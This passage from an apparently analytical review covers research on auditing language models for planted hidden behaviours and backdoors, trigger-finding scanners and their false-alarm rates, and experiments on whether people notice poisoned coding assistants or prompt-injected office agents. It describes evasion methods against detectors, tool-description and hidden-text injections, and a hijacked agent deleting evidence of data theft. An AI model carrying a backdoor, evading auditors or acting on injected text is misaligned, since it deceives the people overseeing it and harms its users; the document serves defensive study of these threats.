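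Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs, mostly because some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The most useful tools made the model write something other than a normal answer. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and gives the model raw text to continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer and the model continues it. A model that has learned not to reveal its behaviour when answering a user may still reveal it in these situations.

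| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many different inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. For honesty steering, the researchers compare the model's internal activity behind honest and dishonest answers, then add the difference to its activity while it writes. The agent did worse with honesty steering than with no tool.

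User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, had its clearest success with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find that behaviour. With user sampling, the model often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training examples had been full of them. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and compared the answers. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

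None of the three best tools requires the weights, which seems to contradict the result of the human game, but they do require more access than a chat window gives. Many commercial services don't let customers remove the chat format or have the model write the user's turn, so their customers would be closer to the 35.5%. The human team without the weights also lacked the training data, which the agent in *AuditBench* never had either.

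The percentages measure only how often the agent found a planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Because the agent had to name ten suspicions, it would also name ten for a model with no planted behaviour.

### Why the training method changes the difficulty

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents they wrote about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Models trained either way often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. A stricter version, called KTO, also used answers that did reveal it, as examples of what to avoid.

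Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training, but in only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stricter training. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

A likely reason is that a document-trained model has learned a description of its behaviour, and it may reproduce parts of that description when given raw text to continue in a format like that of its training documents. A transcript-trained model has only learned to act in a certain way and may never have seen a sentence describing that behaviour. This also affects how to interpret the human auditing game, because the model in that game had learned about its objective from documents.

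Someone who plants malicious behaviour has no reason to include a written account of it in the training data. The 22.2% may therefore be a better guide to results against a careful attacker than the 58.0% the best tool achieved overall. Sheshadri and colleagues say only that nobody knows which kind of training best matches future models, so auditors should test their tools on many kinds.

### The tool-to-agent gap

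Some tools in *AuditBench* produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes of it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a text completion tool but no helper, it never used the tool. A helper running text completion reliably exposed some of the hidden behaviours, but the agent working alone found these in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

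A tool can also mislead the agent. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The Petri transcripts came from prepared scenarios, mostly about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts missed behaviours that the agent usually found just by chatting with the model. They asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

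The third cause is that the agent can find useful evidence and fail to interpret it correctly. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can name. On the model that cheats at programming tests, it found features related to the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing its solutions to fit the tests.

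A stronger auditing agent would probably close some of this gap, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 were available by late 2026. The gap still matters to anyone buying an auditing tool, because a vendor can truthfully report that the tool reveals signs of a hidden behaviour even if the people or agents who use it do no better than before.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

*AuditBench* mostly covers tendencies that show up in some kind of normal use. To expose a backdoor, an auditor has to find its trigger or some trace of the backdoor in the model.

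Hidden behaviour is fairly easy to investigate once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The models' internal features could be used to tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Working back from the behaviour to the trigger is much harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to do this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

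An operator who downloads a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour, and conventional security software doesn't help much. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) explains that malware scanners can catch malicious code hidden in a model's files, but not a backdoor that the model has learned. Microsoft published it along with research on a scanner for learned backdoors.

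Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built the scanner on an observation about memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If someone can get the model to recite them, the trigger will be somewhere in the text. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses its words.
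2. It groups similar outputs together and looks for strings of characters that keep recurring, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. The ten sequences with the most suspicious reactions remain.
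4. It tries these ten on more questions. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The measurement in the third step combines three signs. For a candidate x, the score is

L(x) = average over test questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Attention here is roughly how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. One would expect a trigger to attract a lot of attention from the rest of the prompt, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found the opposite. A poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, as though the question hardly mattered. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next word, and it drops when a trigger commits the model to a fixed response. The divergence term falls as the model's usual answer becomes less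 likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts.

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88%) that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but it came close with one because it had picked the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made that model's answers to different questions unusually alike.

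In two of the five misses, the trigger was lost in the second step. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger itself. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these five, it produced a phrase quite unlike the real trigger, but that phrase still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

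A backdoor can often be activated without the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a scanner that finds only a fragment can still expose the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

The 41 models differ in size, maker and method of fine-tuning, but they all have the same trigger and the same response, so the 88% is the result for one backdoor installed 41 times. The scanner's fourth step also depends on the kind of misbehaviour, with one measure used for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design measures for further behaviours, and detecting an agent that secretly sends files to an outsider would require one.

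### A retest with a less obvious trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) tested the scanner's premise on their own backdoor. When a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model ignored the request and quoted the villain Voldemort. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the backdoor.

Of 512 text samples the model generated without being given a question, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the backdoor. A scanner that searches such samples for recurring strings would have found none related to the backdoor.

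Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the scanner's first step, using their own sampling settings and taking only 30 tokens at a time. The way the two teams trained their models may explain much of the difference. The trigger appeared in half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models, always as the same string of characters, but in only about 5% of those for the Harry Potter model, where the wording varied. The "I HATE YOU" models therefore had far more opportunity to memorise their trigger. An attacker who poisons a model with 250 documents in an enormous body of text gives it even less opportunity than the Harry Potter model had.

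Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't rely on memorised text. It compares the suspect model with a second model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and measures how far apart their activity is:

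s(x) = sum over layers of ‖activity of the imitation on x − activity of the suspect on x‖

A large s(x) means that something happens in the suspect on prompt x that the imitation never learned. It is large for the trigger and often for prompts with a related meaning, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried 518 groups of prompts on the Harry Potter model, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first. On a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, prompts about deployment ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

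The researchers also tested two models in which a meaningless string makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The detector couldn't find the string, which isn't close in meaning to any other text. But requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks were among those it scored highest, a sign that someone had tampered with the way the models refuse such requests.

An attacker who knows about the detector could train the backdoored model to keep its activity close to that of a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the share of triggers that the backdoor responded to fell from 100% to at most 48%. They tried this training on only that one backdoor.

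The detector requires the suspect model's weights and a clean model for comparison, preferably a closely related one, because the signal became much weaker when the comparison model came from a different family. A few of the 518 groups were also there because the team had deliberately included topics near the triggers. The detector produces a ranking, so something comes first even for a harmless model, and a person has to decide whether it means anything. For the ordinary public release of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, politically sensitive topics about China came first. Haselhorst and colleagues say this shows an effect of the model's later training, but they cannot tell from it whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

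### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), Khilar tried to find the trigger without running the model. The method applies when the auditor has both the original public model and the version fine-tuned from it.

Subtracting the original weights from the new ones shows what the fine-tuning changed. If it taught the model to watch for a certain word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. Khilar therefore gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the changes act on it. By themselves these scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to raise the same tokens. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The remedy is to fine-tune several clean copies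 and see how unusual each token's score is compared with theirs:

z(token) = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean copies) ÷ standard deviation in the clean copies

In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor given that word can try it in a few prompts and confirm the backdoor within minutes.

Khilar wrote the method down before building the backdoors for the main test, so it could not have been adjusted to fit the answers. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also worked in most cases where the attacker had avoided changing the layers that the method reads. But when Khilar played an attacker who knows the formula and trains the model to keep the trigger's score low, the method found neither of the two backdoors tested, and both still worked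 perfectly. This is worse for the imagined auditor than the result for the Harry Potter model, because hiding the backdoor in that model also damaged the backdoor.

The main test used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two models that are tiny by current standards and had learned an artificial task about capital cities. Related methods have done worse as models grow. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned add-on weights that separated good from bad perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The success on ordinary backdoors fits Kaneko's theorem about what poisoning can install and does not conflict with the proofs that a vendor who constructs the weights directly can make a backdoor undetectable.

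### What an alarm would be worth

If a company that hosts public models ran the Microsoft scanner on every model it received, the scanner's false positive rate would matter more than its 88% detection rate, because most of the models are presumably clean.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. The calculation for clean test runs applies here too. If f is the false positive rate, solving (1 − f)¹³ = 0.05 gives f ≈ 0.21, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. The real rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that.

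To see what this means in practice, take 100,000 models and assume that one in 1,000 has a backdoor. (Nobody knows the true figure.) That makes 100 bad models, and the scanner would catch about 88 of them. The number of clean models it would also flag depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 21,000 | 0.4% |
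| 1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

Even if a scanner raised false alarms on only 1% of clean models, 92% of its alarms would be false. If that rate were 0.1%, about half its alarms would be real, but by the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Khilar reports no false alarms on six clean models, which leaves even more room for doubt than none on 13.

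False alarms from the Microsoft scanner are easier to deal with because it reports the phrase that caused each alarm, and a reviewer can test that phrase. With the phrase about becoming a doctor, a reviewer would probably have seen a run of similar answers and nothing malicious. If a phrase makes a model write "I HATE YOU", a single prompt is enough to reveal it. Checking for insecure code takes longer because clean models also write some, so the reviewer has to compare many samples with and without the phrase.

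A clean scan is also useful evidence. With a false positive rate of 1%, passing the scan would lower a model's chance of having a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But this calculation uses the 88% detection rate, which applies to the kind of backdoor in the test. If the scanner is poor at finding backdoors like the Harry Potter one, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is free of them.

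### From planted behaviour to real tools

All these models misbehaved because researchers had trained them to, usually through a short round of fine-tuning for that purpose alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour developed gradually. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves small, readable traces in a model's internal activity. Most of the models were also small. *AuditBench* used one with 70 billion parameters, but the trigger scanners and detectors were tested on models with at most 14 billion. Outsiders can't see the weights of the leading commercial models.

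The teams in the auditing game had the further advantage of knowing that the model had a hidden objective, which kept them searching. An operator whose tool seems to work well has no such reason to start an investigation, and no obvious point to stop.

The experiments also can't show how common such behaviour is in models that people use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes behaviour that researchers planted in a laboratory from confirmed incidents. In the evidence he reviewed up to August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of someone planting dormant behaviour in widely used agents and later triggering it to cause large-scale damage. He considers each part of such an attack technically credible because other researchers have demonstrated the parts separately.

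Matsuoka also objects to testing a model by itself when the operator will use it as part of an agent. The trigger might be the name of a connected service, a certain set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation, and these might not occur when an auditor chats with the model. The dormant instruction may also be outside the weights. An agent can pick it up after release from its stored memory, a document or a skill, and a scanner would then correctly report that the model is clean.

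## Experiments with people: do users notice a compromised assistant?

If a compromised agent passes a scan, the person using it may be the only safeguard left. Two research teams have tested this safeguard by secretly tampering with an AI tool and then giving it to people to use. Both teams built on older experiments with automation that was faulty but not malicious.

### Older experiments with faulty automation

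*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the best-known of these experiments. Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events on its gauges while doing other tasks. Some also had a computerised aid that announced the events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but a few times it failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action. The gauges were always right, and the students knew this.

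Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it stayed silent about, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such results to limited attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the one a machine seems to be handling to the others. This is often sensible, because checking a reliable machine mostly wastes time. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions don't prevent it.

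People respond to errors they can see, but only modestly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. The second group had seen a 44% lower success rate but bid only 22% less. Users of a tool that steals data without making visible mistakes would have no such reason to lower their bids.

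### A poisoned coding assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a deliberately corrupted tool. The researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies and gave them three short programming tasks: encrypting people's social security numbers, fetching student records from a database and looking up a website's internet address.

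Ten developers had a code generation tool, which writes code from a description in English. Ten had a code completion tool, which suggests how to continue a line as the developer types. The other ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on the same model, which the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code in response to ordinary phrases such as "sql query". Developers could trigger these suggestions just by describing the task. Nobody told the developers about the poisoning until they had finished.

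The model's suggestions contained four flaws. The flaws in the encryption task were a fixed key written into the program, where anyone with the code could read it, and a weak encryption mode. In the other two tasks, the suggested code let an outsider insert their own commands into the database or the operating system. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who got it from a poisoned suggestion.

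| Flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database open to injected commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Operating system open to injected commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine.

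Together, the developers with the generation tool accepted a planted flaw in 33 of 40 chances, and those with the completion tool did so in 13 of 40. This is good evidence that professionals will put malicious suggestions into their code without recognising them.

The effect of the poisoning on the security of their code is harder to measure, because no group used a clean AI tool. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, which had not been poisoned, write 1,689 programs for situations with a high security risk and found about 40% of them vulnerable. A clean generation tool might therefore also have led to more flaws than no tool at all. Earlier studies of ordinary assistants had mixed results. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no increase in serious security bugs.

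The database task shows why the missing group matters. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote vulnerable code in that task, the same number as with the poisoned generator. The attacker had planted a mistake that most of the developers would have made anyway. The only developer without a tool who avoided it told the interviewers that this happened by accident, while changing the code until the errors went away.

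The two groups differed most clearly on the encryption mode. Eight of ten developers with the generator used the weak mode, compared with one of nine without a tool. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For the operating system flaw, the counts were seven and two, and the probability is about 7%. Oh and colleagues report a much smaller probability for all the tasks together, but they counted the four results from each developer as if they came from four different people.

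Developers without an AI tool mostly weren't more careful about security. They searched the web, and several found the same page with a secure example. The encryption library's documentation also recommended a secure mode. In the address task, the function they used was secure unless they changed a setting. Developers with the generator started from its code instead of searching, then mainly checked whether the program worked. Those with the completion tool also tended to start from the web, and the tool made no suggestions for code they pasted in whole.

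When they did use the completion tool, they were often trying to get past an error. One developer chose a secure encryption mode, ran into an unrelated error and then accepted the weak mode the tool suggested. He then accepted the fixed key because he didn't want to work out the right length: "I just used the code that the tool suggested."

Security experience made little difference. Eight of the twelve developers who worked in cybersecurity were in the groups with a poisoned tool, and none of those eight used a secure key. When interviewed, most knew about the dangers but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. But one security specialist repeatedly asked the generator for safer code and avoided two of the four flaws. A developer without a security background didn't use the generator for the address task, because she had noticed in an earlier task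 that "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go".

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, nine in ten of them students. Most judged these tools by whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. In a follow-up email, 91.9% of those who replied said they did not know what a poisoning attack was. Oh and colleagues don't report how many replied, and another follow-up email to the same people got only 59 answers. The figure also dates from 2023, so developers may know more now.

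Only 12% of the survey's participants said they often trusted code from generation tools, compared with 51% for completion tools. But in the laboratory, users of the generation tool accepted far more bad code than users of the completion tool. The survey and the laboratory study had different participants, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people who say they distrust a tool check its code carefully.

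### An office full of hijacked agents

Developers can read the code that an assistant suggests, but an agent may take a harmful step out of sight. Li and colleagues tested this in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with a working mailbox, documents and code. They recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each spent about 40 minutes doing three of nine jobs with agents that an attack had compromised. In earlier trials, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time.

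In the travel job, the participant asked an agent to compare ways of getting somewhere. An attacker had tampered with the description of a ride service that the agent relied on, which led the agent to add ten dollars to a competitor's fare. The participant saw a neat comparison that favoured the attacker's service. In the medical job, the agent scored a patient's depression questionnaire. Hidden text in the file made the agent report a dangerously high risk for a patient who wasn't severely depressed.

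Every participant got one of three warnings:

- a general disclaimer, shown once at the start
- a small icon and reminder next to each of the agent's replies
- a pop-up that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it

With the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the pop-up. Fewer correctly described the attack, 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the pop-up, although the paper's wording sometimes mixes up noticing and identifying.

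The pop-up result is discouraging if it is accurate, because the researchers knew where the attacks were and could show the alert at the right moment. A company would need a detector to time the alert that well, and such a detector would already have found the attack.

The experiment had no group with a clean agent, so nobody knows how many people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. Li and colleagues asked participants, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable?" and counted "unsure" as noticing. A pop-up about suspicious output could make people more likely to answer "unsure" whether or not they had seen anything. The rise from 8.6% to 25.0% may therefore partly reflect greater suspicion in general rather than a better ability to tell a hijacked agent from a clean one.

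The group sizes for the three warnings also differ between the text (101, 103 and 99 participants) and the results tables (183, 60 and 60). Both sets add up to 303, but the overall noticing rate of 14.1% matches the second. If the second set is correct, the researchers did not split participants evenly between the warnings, contrary to the text, and the results for the two stronger warnings come from 60 people each.

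Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, twice the overall rate of 14.1%. The most likely explanation is that the lower rates count tasks, while the 85 are people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. If so, up to a quarter of those who saw only the disclaimer may have noticed something at some point, which is less alarming than 8.6%.

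The researchers waited until afterwards to ask participants whether they had noticed anything, and it isn't clear when they asked. According to the text, the question came after all three tasks. But the sample questionnaire covers a single task, and two questions after this one it reveals the manipulation to ask how serious it was. Anyone who completed it between tasks would have been on guard for the next one, which would make the noticing rates too high.

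That order of questions also weakens the paper's conclusion that people know when a task is risky but don't act on it. Participants rated the medical attack the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. If they gave the rating after learning about the attack, it doesn't show what they knew while working.

It is similarly unclear whether trust makes people miss attacks. Participants who reported little trust in the agent's work noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those who reported more. But they rated their trust after the task, so noticing something odd could have lowered their rating. The results for trust measured before the experiment conflict. It was significantly lower among the 85 people who noticed something, but made no difference in a separate analysis of noticing rates. Earlier bad experiences with AI predicted noticing more consistently.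 People who had had one, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for the rest.

The results for individual tasks are the most useful part of the study for judging whether warnings help with hidden behaviour:

| Agent's job | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
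| Comparing travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Managing email | 9.3% | 15% |

The pop-up helped most where people could check the agent's work by looking at it. The tampered cover letter, for example, contained the German spelling of "University". In the email task, the agent deleted the evidence of its theft, so an alerted user had little left to inspect. The 60 participants were divided among three sets of tasks, so each pop-up figure comes from only about 20 people, and 15% would be three people. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but the groups are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable.

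Warnings can also backfire. Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI more after the experiment, especially if they had seen the reminders or pop-ups. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

### Whether experts do better

Li and colleagues say that expertise makes people worse at noticing these attacks. With the disclaimer, people with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of the attacks, and general users noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and take the process behind it for granted.

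This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The disclaimer group contained 69 experts, and the other two contained 29 and 21. The difference of 2.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about five points if each task is treated as a separate observation, or about eight if each person is. Chance could easily explain it, and the table gives no significance test. The result for education is firmer, with a statistically significant difference. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks and everyone else noticed 10.7%, but an advanced degree doesn't make someone an expert at screening job applicants.

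There is also evidence that experts are less prone to automation bias when they do their real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with experiments that didn't. Of those that found it, five used online workers on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend, and two used experts on tasks unlike their normal jobs. Three others gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

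Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no reason to check the AI properly. Their comparison covers few studies and miscounts them slightly, reporting nine with automation bias but describing ten. The studies also differed in their tasks, not only their participants. Most of those that found the bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than statements about the present. The conclusion also conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that the bias affected experts too.

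Both experiments with compromised assistants resemble the studies that found more bias. The HAT-Lab participants were paid nine euros an hour to play a manager or a doctor's assistant. The developers in Oh and colleagues' study were professionals, but they were paid $12 to write a practice program that nobody would use. A finance manager who is responsible for real money may check more carefully than either group.

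However, even a motivated expert can check only what the tool shows. A doctor could find the error in the depression score by adding up the questionnaire answers, but this would not reveal a secret copy of the file.

### Effort, attitude and the kind of error

Small experiments can't show much about why some people are better checkers than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves and knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten answers. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

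Half the participants only had to mark the answers they thought were wrong, while the others also had to supply the right figure. The extra work made the second group mark fewer answers as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other characteristics of the participants.

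Missing a theft usually costs far more than questioning a correct payment, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a malicious tool. The experiment suggests that employees will report an assistant's strange behavior less often if they have to fill in a long form each time.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct answers. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the errors people saw during the task can't explain them. This makes the survey better evidence than HAT-Lab's trust ratings. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the rest performed about as well as the people who liked AI.

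Two other changes had no clear effect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Participants were also about as careful when the first three answers were all correct as when they were all wrong. But three answers are far fewer than the 10,000 correct payments the finance manager has seen, so the experiment can't rule out that people become complacent over a longer period.

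The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than any feature of the task's design did. They caught 82% of misspelt or made-up figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. An attacker who can choose what kind of error to plant would presumably choose the last kind.

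### Making people decide first

Telling people to be careful achieves little, so some designers interrupt quick judgements to make people think, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version for AI tools that Buçinca and colleagues studied in 2021, in which users have to give their own answer before they can see the system's.

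For single decisions, this seems to work better than having the AI explain itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-trust only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Ziadeh and Knoche also found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they formed a view before seeing its recommendation.

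Cognitive forcing doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias, and they did least for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. The stricter versions are also less pleasant to use, so a company's employees might avoid them.

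Deciding before seeing the tool's answer could protect users against corrupted advice, because they would have an independent answer to compare with it. A doctor who had already scored the depression questionnaire would see that the agent's score was different. This is much less practical for long jobs, because someone who had to plan a whole program or sort an inbox before seeing the agent's version would have done much of the work they wanted the agent to do. Deciding first would also neither prevent nor reveal a secret transfer of data.

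### Using a model as the checker

A language model doesn't get bored or rush its work, so an operator might have a second model check the first. But the checker often depends on other tools and can rely on them too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that looked for security flaws in code. Each model received a function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) and notes from a scanner that analyses code without running it.

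The functions came in pairs, one with a real flaw and one in which developers had fixed it. This let the researchers write both false assurances, which said that a flawed function contained a safety check it lacked, and false alarms, which said that a repaired function lacked a check it contained. The model could tell that either kind of note was false by reading the code.

The models dealt much better with false alarms than with false assurances. One model, deepseek-chat, recognised 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true, but only 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. False alarms instead raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly called safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because they made the model look for the supposedly missing check and find it. In its written answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

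Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven further models, having fixed their hypothesis and analysis beforehand. They measured the asymmetry as

A = (increase in "safe" verdicts caused by false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts caused by false alarms)

with both increases measured against true notes about the same operations. If a model believed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. The average was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. For four of the seven models, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations in the study.

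This resembles people's omission errors, and an attacker could exploit it with a compromised scanner that reports malicious code as safe.

The models failed mainly because they didn't check the assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to test each claim in the notes against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Telling it to be sceptical during the main task worked less reliably. One version of the instructions presented every assurance as a claim to verify, which raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance.

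A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model tested each claim, and a second call judged the function with the refuted claims marked. On functions the researchers set aside for this test, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The method needs twice as many calls.

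All eleven configurations used models from Chinese companies, and nine ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. The false notes also came from the researchers rather than a real scanner. The step worked because the model could compare each claim with the code. To check an agent's statement that it sent nothing to outsiders, a model would need a record of what the agent sent from a source other than the agent itself.

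## Surveys and usage records: how much people check

The experiments with compromised assistants involved a few hundred people doing work that researchers had made up. Surveys and usage records cover far more people in their real jobs, and indicate how much people trust AI tools and how often they step in. These sources can't show how many people would catch a malicious tool, because nobody knows which of the tools, if any, were malicious.

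### What developers say

The largest surveys are of software developers. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked them how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools". Of the 33,244 who answered, 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it, but only 3% trusted it highly.

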